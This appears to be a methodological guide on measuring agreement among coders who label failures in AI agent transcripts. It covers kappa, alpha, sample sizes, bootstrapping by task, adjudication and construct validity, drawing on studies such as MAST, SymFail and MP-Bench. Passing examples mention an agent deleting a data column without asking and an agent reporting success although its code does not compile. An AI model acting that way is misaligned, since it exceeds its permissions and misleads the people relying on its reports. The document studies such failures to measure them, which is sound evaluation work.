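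Kappa can be high even when one coder's errors bias the comparison between models. Suppose models A and B each fail in 20 of 100 runs. Coder 1 makes no mistakes, but coder 2 wrongly marks eight of B's clean runs as failures, perhaps because B describes its steps at greater length. Kappa across all 200 runs is 0.88, yet B's failure rate is eight percentage points higher than A's in coder 2's labels. A team that wants to rank models should therefore count, for each model, how many transcripts only coder 1 marked as failures and how many only coder 2 did. In this example, both counts are zero for A, but they are zero and eight for B.

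Reidsma and Carletta found the same contrast for labels used to train a classifier, a program that learns to assign the labels. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, simulated coders who made different kinds of errors, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest. When coders made random mistakes, the mistakes had little effect on what the network learned, even at low kappas. The network's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because the coders had mislabeled some of the test items.

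When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, which raised its test score. Measured accuracy was then too high at kappas below about 0.55 if the items' features predicted the correct label very strongly, and could be too high even at a kappa above 0.8 if the features were weak. Krippendorff's original advice likewise applied only if disagreement looked like random noise.

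To check for patterns in coders' disagreements, Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagreed and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. This works for schemes with several mutually exclusive categories. It doesn't work for a yes/no label, because every disagreement consists of one yes and one no. For those labels, the team has to compare the number of items that only the first coder marked yes with the number that only the second did.

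The level of agreement needed also depends on the consequences of a mistake. ATLAS.ti advises stricter criteria if the results could put someone's life at risk. A claim that a model almost never deletes data without permission should meet a higher standard than a list of common formatting errors.

### How many transcripts to code twice

A label's agreement coefficient depends mainly on the transcripts in which the label appears. To see a label *k* times, a team needs about *k*/*p* random transcripts, where *p* is the share of transcripts that carry the label. If 5% of transcripts carry it, the label will appear about 2.5 times in 50 transcripts, and the team needs about 400 to see it 20 times. MAST's published kappa of 0.88 is based on ten transcripts, in which such a label would appear 0.5 times on average.

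The standard error of kappa shows how much those appearances are worth. For two coders and a yes/no label, it is approximately the square root of

(1 − κ)/*n* × [(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ) / (2*p*(1 − *p*))],

where *n* is the number of transcripts. The table gives the range in which the measured kappa would fall about 95% of the time if the true kappa were 0.8.

| Transcripts coded twice | Label in 30% of transcripts | Label in 5% of transcripts |
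|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62–0.98 | 0.41–1.00 |
| 150 | 0.69–0.91 | 0.57–1.00 |
| 400 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.66–0.94 |
| 1,600 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.73–0.87 |

The approximation is rough when the rare label appears only a few times, but it clearly shows that small samples leave kappa uncertain. With 50 transcripts, a team could measure agreement almost anywhere from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Even with 20 appearances of the rare label, the team cannot distinguish a kappa of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

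Krippendorff has a rule for choosing the sample size, based on work by Daniel Bloch and Helena Kraemer. In ATLAS.ti's example, two coders using four equally common codes need 139 codings to show that alpha is at least 0.800 at the 5% significance level, or 81 for a minimum of 0.667. These totals count both coders' codings, so 139 codings are about 70 transcripts that both coders read. For a label that applies to 5% of transcripts, the same formula gives about 280 transcripts for 0.800 and 165 for 0.667.

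These numbers are optimistic because the formula in effect assumes that true agreement is halfway between the minimum and 1, or 0.9 when the minimum is 0.8. If true agreement is 0.85, the team needs more than 1,600 transcripts to show that agreement exceeds 0.8 on a label that applies to 5% of them. *CATEKAPPA* (2026), an R package with a graphical interface, does similar sample-size calculations for two to six coders and lets the user set the power, the chance that the test will confirm good agreement when it exists.

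Few teams can code 1,600 long transcripts twice, so a realistic plan is to choose the few labels that matter most, make the sample large enough to estimate agreement on the rarest of them, and report agreement on the other labels with confidence intervals.

### Enriched samples

If a failure is rare, the team can include more transcripts that are likely to contain it. To study unauthorised deletions, for example, it can search for delete commands and draw half the sample from the matches. The coders then see many more cases in the same reading time, and their disagreements show where the definition is weak.

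Enriching a sample with failures raises kappa even if the coders are no better, because the same error rate gives a higher kappa when a failure is less rare. The resulting kappa applies only to that sample, so the team has to weight the results to estimate kappa for ordinary runs.

Suppose a search matches 200 of 2,000 transcripts. Two coders read 100 of the matches and 100 of the other 1,800, so each match they read represents two transcripts and each non-match they read represents 18.

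| | Both mark it | Only coder 1 | Only coder 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 matches | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 100 others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| Weighted total | 98 | 28 | 28 | 1,846 |

Adding the first two rows without weighting gives a kappa of 0.83, while the weighted counts give 0.76. If the coders had agreed that the failure was absent from the two disputed transcripts in the second row, the weighted kappa would have been 0.90. Two transcripts out of 200 make that difference because each stands for 18, so the weighted figure can be much less certain than the sample size suggests.

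Coders should not know which transcripts came from the search, or they will expect to find the failure in them. The search terms also affect which cases enter the sample. A search for "delete" will miss a transcript in which an agent empties a table by overwriting it, and coders would probably disagree most about such unusual cases.

### A confidence interval that resamples tasks

A published coefficient needs a confidence interval, which shows how much the figure might change with another sample of transcripts. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which a program randomly resamples the coded items with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The program recalculates the coefficient on the new sample, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

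Hayes and Krippendorff found an alpha of 0.76 for their 40 newspaper articles, with a bootstrap interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Their program also estimates the probability that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum. This was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. This estimate is more useful than a test of whether agreement is better than chance, because coders can do much better than chance and still be too inconsistent to rely on.

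That interval may be too narrow, because the program resamples pairs of judgments, and ten pairs can come from the same article. In simulations for *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), another R package, the bootstrap that Krippendorff recommended in 2016 produced 95% intervals that contained the true alpha only 74% of the time. According to *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022), the customary bootstrap gets rapidly worse as alpha rises and produces very poor intervals in small samples, so both problems affect a team that gets a high alpha from 50 transcripts.

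Agent transcripts also pose a problem because evaluators often run the same task several times, and coders tend to face the same question in each run. If a task requires the agent to re-read a settings file, two coders who disagree about re-reading may disagree on every run. Such runs don't meet Hayes and Krippendorff's requirement that the units be independent.

The remedy is to resample whole tasks. The program draws as many tasks as the original sample had, and for each task drawn it takes all the runs, with both coders' labels.

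Suppose there are 20 tasks with five runs each. Each coder marks a label in 30 of the 100 transcripts, and they disagree on ten, which are all the runs of two tasks. Kappa is 0.76. With the chance level held fixed to keep the arithmetic simple, the two methods give very different intervals:

| What the program resamples | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | 0.62–0.88 |
| 20 tasks | 0.40–1.00 |

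The narrow interval is calculated as if the ten disagreements were independent, although they came from two ambiguous tasks. Another set of 20 tasks could easily have included no ambiguous tasks like these, or five. A team that can code 100 transcripts twice should therefore take them from as many tasks as possible.

A bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in kappa if the coders never disagreed in the sample. Every resample then also has a kappa of 1, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, even if the label appeared only three times.

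### Two datasets in which agreement depends on the question

For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Three experienced annotators named the agent or component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest point where failure became inevitable. In the first round, which they did independently, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.

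The decisive step is harder to agree on than the agent because a run has many more steps than agents, and because the definition requires annotators to judge what could still have happened. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check it, the decisive step is the failed check. An annotator who overlooks the checker's role will choose the earlier step. If agreement requires an exact match, choosing step 12 instead of 13 counts as much against agreement as choosing 12 instead of 30.

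By Krippendorff's standard, the agent labels support tentative conclusions and the step labels fall just short of that. Both are "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The agent labels seem good enough to show a developer which component to work on, but the step labels are a weak basis for deciding which of two automatic methods with similar scores is better. The two best methods in the study found the right step in 30.3% and 33.3% of runs, a difference of about seven runs out of 220. It is also hard to calculate a confidence interval for either alpha, because Chen and colleagues divided the runs evenly among the annotators without stating how many runs were coded by more than one of them, and they treat repeated runs of a task as independent.

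*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies each unsafe run in a set of 1,000 synthetic runs separately by where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm followed. Three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe runs, and the study compares their labels with the dataset's final ones.

| Question | Categories | Match with the final labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
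| Risk source | 8 | 82–86% | 84.7% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 60–72% | 67.3% |
| Real-world harm | 10 | 80–88% | 84.7% |

Coders had to choose one "dominant" failure mode for each run, even when several were plausible, and Li and colleagues say that these categories are close in meaning. Coders applied the failure modes less consistently than any other part of the scheme, which should worry anyone who wants to publish a breakdown by failure mode.

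These percentages are not corrected for chance, and they compare each coder with an answer key rather than with the other coders. The coders who matched 60% and 72% of the failure modes could have agreed with each other on between 32% and 88% of the runs. Fifty runs provide fewer than four cases per failure mode on average, which is too few to show which modes the coders confused.

The answer key has a weakness too, because its reviewers may have accepted plausible labels that they would not have chosen themselves. A program generated the runs and their labels, and reviewers then checked the labels and corrected 67 failure modes, or about 13% of the unsafe runs. The students, who chose labels independently, disagreed with the final failure mode in 33% of cases.

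Even so, the labels are good enough to support one of the study's conclusions. The best model matched only 16.5% of the failure modes, so far below the students' score that no plausible amount of error in the labels could explain the difference. The same labels would be much less useful for ranking two models that scored 65% and 70%.

### Agreement after discussion

After the first round, the annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* discussed every run that any of them had marked as uncertain, then checked samples of each other's work. The final labels were unanimous, so an alpha calculated from them would be 1.00 for both questions. The same would be true for almost any codebook, however vague, if the annotators kept talking until they agreed.

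This is why Krippendorff wants coders to work independently, and why Chen and colleagues were right to report the figures from before the discussion. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but agreement reached that way can also reflect who argued best or who gave way.

A team can test whether its discussions are reproducible by having two separate panels code the same transcripts. Each panel settles its own disagreements, and the team then calculates agreement between the two sets of final labels.

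### What to do with a weak label

If a label's agreement is too low for its intended use, a team has four options.

Redefining a code with low agreement is the best choice when coders disagree about a boundary that the codebook can settle, such as whether re-reading a file counts as repeating a step. The team then has to measure agreement again on new transcripts.

Merging a category with a neighbour helps when coders see the same event but give it different names. In Landis and Koch's multiple sclerosis data, neurologists classed 149 patients in Winnipeg as certain, probable, possible or doubtful cases, and kappa was only 0.21. Combining "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful" raises it to 0.41, but loses two distinctions that a doctor might need. Merging doesn't help if one coder sees a failure and the other sees nothing. Artstein and Poesio point out that merging categories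 afterwards is not the same as running the study with fewer categories, so the merged label needs a new test.

A team can drop a label that nobody needs, or that coders still cannot apply after several revisions, because it only adds noise to a breakdown. The team should still name the labels it dropped and give their agreement coefficients. Otherwise, readers will see only the labels that had high enough agreement and think the scheme was more reliable than it was.

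A team can report a dangerous failure with a warning, however poor the agreement, because the failure may be too important to leave out. Suppose two coders read 400 transcripts. Both mark the failure in eight, and each marks it in six more that the other does not. Kappa is about 0.56. The team can report that both coders found the failure in 2% of transcripts and at least one found it in 5%, and publish the 12 disputed transcripts so that readers can judge them.

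A low coefficient in a small sample may also be due to chance. When 14 labels are tested on 50 transcripts, one or two will probably look unreliable for this reason. Before merging or dropping a rare label, the team should code more transcripts that are likely to contain it.

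## What to do when coders disagree

A low kappa shows that coders disagree but not why, and a team needs to know the reason before it chooses a final label. If the definition allows two readings, for instance, a vote only shows which reading more coders held.

### Four sources of disagreement

Coders disagree because one of them made a mistake, the codebook is unclear, the transcript lacks the evidence needed to decide, or the question has more than one defensible answer.

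In the sales import, a coder who misses the repetition because they skimmed past the second error message has made a slip. The two readers who argued over whether the retries counted as "repeats a step" disagreed because the codebook was unclear. If the log had cut off the database's replies, coders would have lacked the evidence to tell whether the import had failed. For the fourth source, suppose the agent had deleted the "region" column from the file and then loaded all 1,204 rows. One coder marks a failure because the agent discarded data without asking. Another considers the deletion a sensible repair because the company only wanted the sales in the table. Both know what happened and understand the label, but the task didn't specify whether the agent could delete the column.

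| Source | Where the disagreements fall | What coders do on a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Scattered across coders, labels and transcripts | Change the label, often before hearing any argument |
| Unclear codebook | On one label or two neighbouring labels, often with one coder marking far more than another | Keep the label and cite the definition |
| Missing evidence | On particular transcripts, across several labels, with low confidence | Hesitate, or change in either direction |
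| Several defensible readings | Where the task leaves the right course open | Keep the label but accept the other coder's reason |

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which give too little context, from vague ones, in which a central concept is poorly defined. The two middle rows of the table follow this distinction. Reading more of the log can settle an ambiguous case, but a vague one requires a better definition.

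Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical version of this division. In their model, the label that coder *i* gives to transcript *j* on occasion *t* depends on five quantities:

- μⱼ, the reading of the transcript that coders share
- δᵢⱼ, the coder's own stable departure from that reading
- βⱼ, how hard the transcript is for everybody
- ρᵢ, the coder's general tendency, such as strictness
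- σᵢⱼₜ, a momentary lapse

No separate term represents the effect of an unclear codebook. The effect appears in ρ if one coder applies labels broadly to every transcript, and in δ if coders differ only on certain kinds of transcript. To separate δ from σ, a team needs the same coder to judge the same transcript more than once, because a considered reading (δ) and a lapse (σ) look the same in a single judgment. Most failure studies collect only one judgment per coder for each transcript.

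### From noise to human label variation

Much of the research on this problem comes from natural language processing, where people label text to train and test language software. The usual practice was to treat disagreement as noise and remove it. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against this practice, using a task in which crowd workers and medical experts identified the relation between two terms in sentences from medical texts. One sentence mentioned a contrast agent and a disease seen in patients who received it. Some people labeled the relation "cause" and others "side effect", and either choice looks reasonable.

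Aroyo and Welty count how many workers chose each relation for each sentence and use the counts to infer why workers disagree. A sentence that workers disagree on is probably vague, two relations that workers often confuse probably overlap, and a worker who disagrees with everyone even on clear sentences is probably careless.

They also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality. Under one set of guidelines, annotators had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the capital counted as placing her in it. Annotators who follow such a rule can agree perfectly and still record something that isn't in the sentence.

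Later studies used more annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowd workers label each of nearly 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They found plausible variation in the labels for at least 20% of the pairs. A few careless workers cannot explain a split of 50 labels into two large groups. A 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues found irreconcilable disagreement in almost every language and image labelling task it covered.

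*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the current term for plausible variation between annotators, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter suggests that two views cannot both hold. She asks researchers to release every annotator's labels for at least part of their data, and notes that they had largely neglected how to tell variation from error.

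By 2026, criticism of the idea that each item has one correct label had become a research field. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from seven conferences and objects to treating annotators as noisy sensors of one truth. In one of the reviewed studies, students and members of vulnerable communities in Chicago labelled tweets for aggression. The community members marked more tweets as aggressive, partly to protect their neighbours. If most of the annotators had been students, a majority vote would have erased that difference.

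### Separating errors from variation

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) devised a way to tell labelling errors from genuine disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the people who chose it still endorses their explanation.

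One item pairs a statement that newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" each with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the claim as following from the statement, but everyone, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation for this label, so it was clearly a slip. Another annotator marked a contradiction and also withdrew it later, but two colleagues found it reasonable. The method classes both labels as errors, although the second looks more like a defensible reading that the annotator changed their mind about.

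| Labels included | Krippendorff's alpha (MASI distance) | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Labels their own authors still endorsed | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Labels that most of the other annotators endorsed | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Alpha rises partly because removing labels that colleagues reject nearly always increases agreement. The last column is more informative, as it shows that some items kept more than one label even after the strictest check. Errors therefore do not explain all the disagreement.

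Weber-Genzel and colleagues report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, but only 129 labels meet their definition of an error, so at most 129 items can contain one. They probably reached 188 by counting every item in which someone withdrew an explanation, even if another explanation still supported the label. Both rates are higher than a team should expect elsewhere, because the items came from a collection chosen for its low agreement.

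Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgments to test whether the annotators behaved as if they shared one truth. If they did, most of the variation should come from hard items. If they held different truths, more should come from the people who wrote the labels and from pairs of people who regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning. Chew and colleagues conclude that the idea of different truths fits better, but their estimates are less clear. The variance was 0.94 for items, 0.23 for particular pairs and 0.02 for label writers. The largest component, 1.16, was for how readily each person accepted explanations in general, which may only be leniency. Four annotators are also too few to estimate differences between people precisely.

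### When one coder finds both answers acceptable

A coder can also be undecided, and a form that offers only "present" and "absent" doesn't record this. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) compares such forced choices with response sets, in which raters tick every answer they consider reasonable.

When coders must choose whether a transcript contains a failure, they can split evenly for different reasons. For one transcript, half of the coders may be sure the failure is present and half sure it is absent. For another, every coder may find both answers reasonable and pick one at random, with half picking "present". The forced choices are split the same way, but 50% of coders would accept "present" for the first transcript and 100% would for the second.

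The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, expresses this as

O = F(E θ).

Here θ describes the sets of answers that raters would endorse after careful thought, E describes their errors, F describes how they choose one answer from a set, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover θ from O, even if raters make no errors, unless the form has a separate option for every possible set. A yes/no label needs only a third option, such as "either is defensible".

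The difference matters when a team uses human labels to choose an LLM judge. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In simulations for the first version, collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the agreement measure.

### What carries over to failure coding

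A label that only one coder gives may still be correct, and the pattern of disagreement can reveal a fault in the taxonomy. In one of Aroyo and Welty's experiments, coders labeling the relations in sentences chose "other" most often, which showed that the list of relations did not suit the sentences. They also found that medical experts often marked a relation because they knew it was true, even though the sentence didn't express it. An engineer who knows a system's usual bugs may read one into a transcript in the same way.

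A database query can settle many failure labels regardless of how the coders vote. For those labels, Aroyo and Welty are wrong to claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative.

Slips are also more likely to explain disagreement when transcripts are long. The VariErr annotators spent about three minutes on each pair of sentences and could see all the evidence at once, but a coder reading thousands of lines can miss a relevant one.

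Failure studies typically use three coders. Three labels can show that a case is disputed, but they give only a very rough idea of how widely. If exactly half of all qualified coders would mark a failure, three of them will still agree unanimously 25% of the time. Aroyo and Welty needed 15 to 20 workers per sentence before the distribution of labels stabilized.

The distribution of coders' labels may not mean much. The share of coders who noticed an error message mostly measures how carefully they read, whereas the share of people who find a joke offensive is worth knowing because those are the people it might offend. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* similarly distinguishes judgments that rest on personal or cultural values from those that need technical reasoning. A label such as "rude to the customer" belongs with the first kind, and the research on offensive language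 applies to it with little change.

### MP-Bench

The benchmark in that paper, MP-Bench, tests how far experts agree when a judgment does depend on technical reasoning. It contains 289 runs of multi-agent systems. Three specialists with at least five years' experience in AI independently recorded whether each step helped cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead.

Of the steps that at least one coder marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The last figure understates agreement, because a step that all three coders marked counts only once. When one coder marked a step, each of the other two had about a 48% chance of having marked it too.

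*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* attributes the disagreement to different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In its main example, one analyst expects the system to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code, so the first sees a failure at a step that the second considers reasonable. A codebook entry about evidence would not resolve this, since the analysts agree on what the agent did.

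That explanation is plausible for some of the steps, but the study cannot show how many. The coders were deliberately given no guidance on which strategy to prefer, so clearer instructions might have reduced the disagreement. They also judged each step only once, and the hand-built systems averaged 33 steps per run, so some steps marked by only one coder may be failures that the other two overlooked. The coders' written reasons would allow a second round like VariErr's, in which each coder judged the others' explanations.

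MP-Bench keeps all the marks and ranks the steps in each run by the share of coders who marked them. A developer can start with the steps that all three coders marked and look at the others later. This works well for debugging, where the order in which a developer checks the steps matters more than the exact count.

### SymFail: three coders and a fourth

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, needed one final record for each failure because they wanted to test ways of repairing failed runs. Their dataset, SymFail, contains 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. They condensed MAST into four labels, any number of which could apply:

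- violation of a task constraint
- repeated or stalled progress
- an unresolved runtime condition, such as an error that the agent never dealt with
- inconsistency between plan, action and outcome

All four coders had a background in software engineering and practised on examples with known labels. Three of them then coded every run independently. Each chose all the labels that applied, named one as primary, and identified the earliest step at which someone could have acted on the error.

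| What the three coders decided | Fleiss' kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set of labels | 0.57 | 52% |
| Primary label | 0.62 | 86% |
| Task constraint | 0.70 | 91% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.37 | 69% |
| Unresolved runtime condition | 0.72 | 79% |
| Plan, action and outcome | 0.69 | 83% |

Coders again disagreed most about repetition. Under a special rule in the guidelines, the label applies only once the transcript has shown that the current plan cannot succeed, so a first failed action or one justified retry is not enough. Luan and colleagues explain that they added this rule because of the low agreement, so the three coders may have worked without it.

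A fourth coder then read each transcript and the three sets of annotations, and wrote the final record. This coder could overrule all three of the others. In the counts below, two records are identical only if they have the same labels, primary label and chosen step.

| The three coders' records | Runs | What the fourth coder did |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 210 | Kept 187, changed 23 |
| Two identical | 214 | Kept the majority's 124 times and the third coder's 48 times, wrote a new record 42 times |
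| All different | 112 | Kept one of them 77 times, wrote a new record 35 times |

In 100 runs (18.7%), the final record matched none of the three coders' records. The fourth coder added 123 labels that none of the three had given and removed 69 that at least one had given. The removed labels included 16 task-constraint labels that all three had agreed on.

Of the 123 additions, 86 were for repeated or stalled progress, which affects that label's count enormously. Luan and colleagues do not state how often each of the three coders used it, but their agreement figures narrow the possibilities. A kappa of 0.374 with 79.2% pairwise agreement means that the three coders marked the label in about 21% of runs on average. Combining this with the 167 runs on which they were not unanimous, and with the 202 final marks that at least one of them had supported, gives these ranges:

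| How the team settles the label | Runs with repeated or stalled progress |
|---|---|
| Majority of the three coders | 11–19% |
| At least one of the three coders | 38–42% |
| Fourth coder's final record | 54% |

Every row uses the same transcripts. A reader who saw only the last figure would conclude that most failed runs involve repeated or stalled progress, but a majority of the original coders saw it in fewer than one run in five.

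The fourth coder may be right. The label also covers agents that don't notice when to stop, and coders who were looking for repeated commands could easily have missed those. But the special rule narrows the label, so it should have led to fewer marks, not more. Nobody repeated the fourth coder's work, so we don't know whether another adjudicator would have made the same changes. Luan and colleagues released all the original annotations and reasons, so someone could check.

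### Ways to reach a final label

**Majority vote** takes little effort and removes isolated false alarms. If three coders each wrongly mark 5% of clean transcripts and their errors are independent, the majority wrongly marks only 0.7%. It works much worse for failures that are easy to miss.

| Share of real failures each coder finds | Majority finds | At least one coder finds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
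| 60% | 65% | 94% |
| 40% | 35% | 78% |

If coders usually overlook a failure, a majority vote is worse at finding it than a single coder. Taking every transcript that anyone marked finds far more, but if three coders each wrongly mark 5% of the clean transcripts, it also includes 14% of them, so someone has to check the marks. Voting separately on each label can also produce a set that no coder chose. If one coder marks labels A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C, every label gets two votes and the final record contains all three. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth (2018)* also argues that a majority vote hides ambiguity in the data.

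Discussion is the best way to correct slips, because one coder can point to the line that another missed. In VariErr's anonymous second round, coders still exchange reasons but are under less pressure to give way, because they don't have to agree.

In **expert adjudication**, one person weighs the evidence and chooses the label, rather than leaving it to a majority vote. In SymFail, the fourth coder rejected the majority's record in 90 of the 214 runs where two coders agreed. An adjudicator who sees only disputed cases will miss errors that all the coders share. SymFail's fourth coder also reviewed the unanimous records and changed 11% of them. However, the final labels are only as consistent as the adjudicator. A second adjudicator can measure this consistency by labeling a sample independently.

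**Annotator models** estimate how reliable each coder is and weight the labels accordingly. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known one in 1979. For a yes/no label, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each transcript.
2. Estimate how common the failure is, how often each coder marks it when it is present, and how often each marks it when it is absent.
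3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each transcript contains the failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the results stop changing.

Imagine a failure present in 20% of transcripts. Coder 1 finds 90% of cases and wrongly marks 2% of clean transcripts. Coders 2 and 3 each find 50% and wrongly mark 10%. If only coder 1 marks a transcript, the two explanations have these weights:

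- failure present: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045
- failure absent: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.013

The probability that the failure is present is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.013), or about 78%, although the majority says it is absent. If coders 2 and 3 mark the transcript and coder 1 does not, the probability is only 39%.

The model assumes that each item has one right answer and that coders make errors independently. If coders 2 and 3 share a mistaken reading of the definition, their agreement makes them look accurate and coder 1 look unreliable. This is what Munir and colleagues mean when they say such models treat cultural differences as random error. A later model called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, but still assumes a single right answer.

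With only three coders, the model has seven unknowns for each label (the failure's prevalence and two rates per coder). The eight possible patterns of answers supply exactly seven independent numbers, so the model can usually fit the data perfectly even if its assumptions are wrong. When a failure is rare, most of those numbers also come from only a handful of transcripts.

**Keeping the full distribution** means recording how many coders gave each label without choosing a final one. This preserves defensible minority readings and lets readers apply their own rule, as the three rows for repeated or stalled progress do. But it also preserves coders' mistakes, so a team should correct those first. It also doesn't give developers a yes or no when they need one.

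### A rule for choosing

A team can deal with the sources of disagreement in order and choose a method only for what remains.

1. **Remove the slips.** Show coders the disputed labels with everyone's reasons but no names, and let each coder keep or change their own label. Include some transcripts on which they all agreed. Save the original labels for calculating agreement.
2. **Look for a weak definition.** If the remaining disputes cluster on one label, rewrite its entry and recode. Voting or adjudicating at this point would hide the fault in the codebook.
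3. **Look for missing evidence.** Check the database, the files or the full log. If they don't settle the question, record "cannot tell".
4. **If the question has a factual answer, adjudicate.** Have a second adjudicator repeat a sample. If there are too many transcripts for that, use a majority vote for failures that coders rarely miss, or an annotator model if at least four or five coders have labelled the same transcripts and their skill varies.
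5. **If several readings are defensible, keep the distribution.** Publish how many transcripts all the coders marked, how many a majority marked, and how many at least one marked.

The first step adds the most time. VariErr's second round took each annotator about 15 hours, after 26 hours of labelling. A team can save time by limiting the step to disputed transcripts and a sample of the rest.

A question can also move from the fifth step back to the second. Both readings of the case where the agent deleted the "region" column are defensible only because the company never decided whether agents may discard data. Once it decides that they must ask first, the codebook can include that rule. Aroyo and Welty's objection to detailed guidelines applies less here, because the company is entitled to set the standard for its own agent, while nobody can decide by rule what a sentence means to its readers.

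## Testing whether the labels mean what they say

Even when coders agree on every use of a label, it may mark something other than what its name suggests. "Incorrect verification", for instance, might mark the runs in which an agent wrote at length about its tests. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes this gap with two terms from the social sciences. A construct is something researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. An operationalization is the procedure they use to measure it indirectly, such as a calculation from changes in pupils' test scores. For a failure label, the construct might be "the agent did not check its work properly", and the operationalization is the codebook entry, the coders who apply it and the part of the transcript they read.

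Collecting more labels can average out random errors but not systematic ones. If people misread a ruler at random, the average of many readings gets close to the true height. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with dating websites, where averaging doesn't help because men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, treats random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity.

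*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, raises the same concern about AI benchmarks. It warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can misdirect research and policy. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven components, six of which correspond to four kinds of evidence about failure labels.

| Evidence | Components | Test |
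|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Content validity | Count the failures that fit no label |
| Distinctness | Discriminant validity | Check which labels occur together and whether each also occurs alone |
| Relation to outside facts | Convergent, predictive and hypothesis validity | Compare the labels with task outcomes, database checks and the effects of changes to the system |
| Fitness for the decision | Consequential validity | Check whether acting on the label has the intended effect |

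The seventh component, face validity, is whether the labels look plausible to people who know the subject.

### Failures that fit no label

To measure coverage, a team needs transcripts that nobody used to build the taxonomy. Readers should describe each failure in their own words before they see the labels, because people tend to find the failures they have just read about. They then match each description to a label or to "none".

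Without a "none" option, coders put a failure that fits no label under the nearest one, which hides the gap in the scheme and distorts that label's count. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. In one, the agents anchored on a midpoint as they sought a consensus. The paper acknowledges that no MAST label fits this cleanly and chooses label 2.4 as the closest, describing it as agents holding different interpretations of the same target. But in MAST, label 2.4 is "information withholding", and nothing in the case involves withholding. The paper assigns the other two cases only to MAST's broad groups. Three selected cases can't show how often MAST lacks a suitable label, but including this one under 2.4 would inflate the count of withheld information.

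### What practitioners recognise

Another way to look for gaps is to ask people who deal with the failures. Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 practitioners about their taxonomy of agent faults. Respondents rated the practical relevance of all 34 fault types from 1 to 5 and could describe anything missing. The mean rating was 3.97, and 122 respondents (83.8%) indicated that the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience. Only one fault type, defects in how a user interface displays information, got a 4 or 5 from fewer than half of the respondents.

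This is good evidence that the names refer to problems developers know. The omissions developers reported may be more useful. One respondent wanted a clearer place for output that looks correct but is logically wrong. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports success although its code does not compile. A taxonomy built from bug reports was likely to miss such false successes. Other respondents mentioned breakdowns in coordination between agents, workflows stuck waiting for human approval, and agents that keep calling services after finishing.

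Respondents rated the fault types but did not label any bug reports, so their recognition of the types cannot show that the researchers put the right faults under each name. The ratings don't support the counts either. The largest of the four main groups, infrastructure faults (155 cases), has the lowest mean rating (3.93), and the smallest, tool and integration faults (62 cases), has the highest (4.04). Respondents with less than six months' experience gave higher ratings on average (4.13) than those with more than a year (3.91). That difference is not statistically significant, but if people were rating faults they had met themselves, ratings should, if anything, rise with experience.

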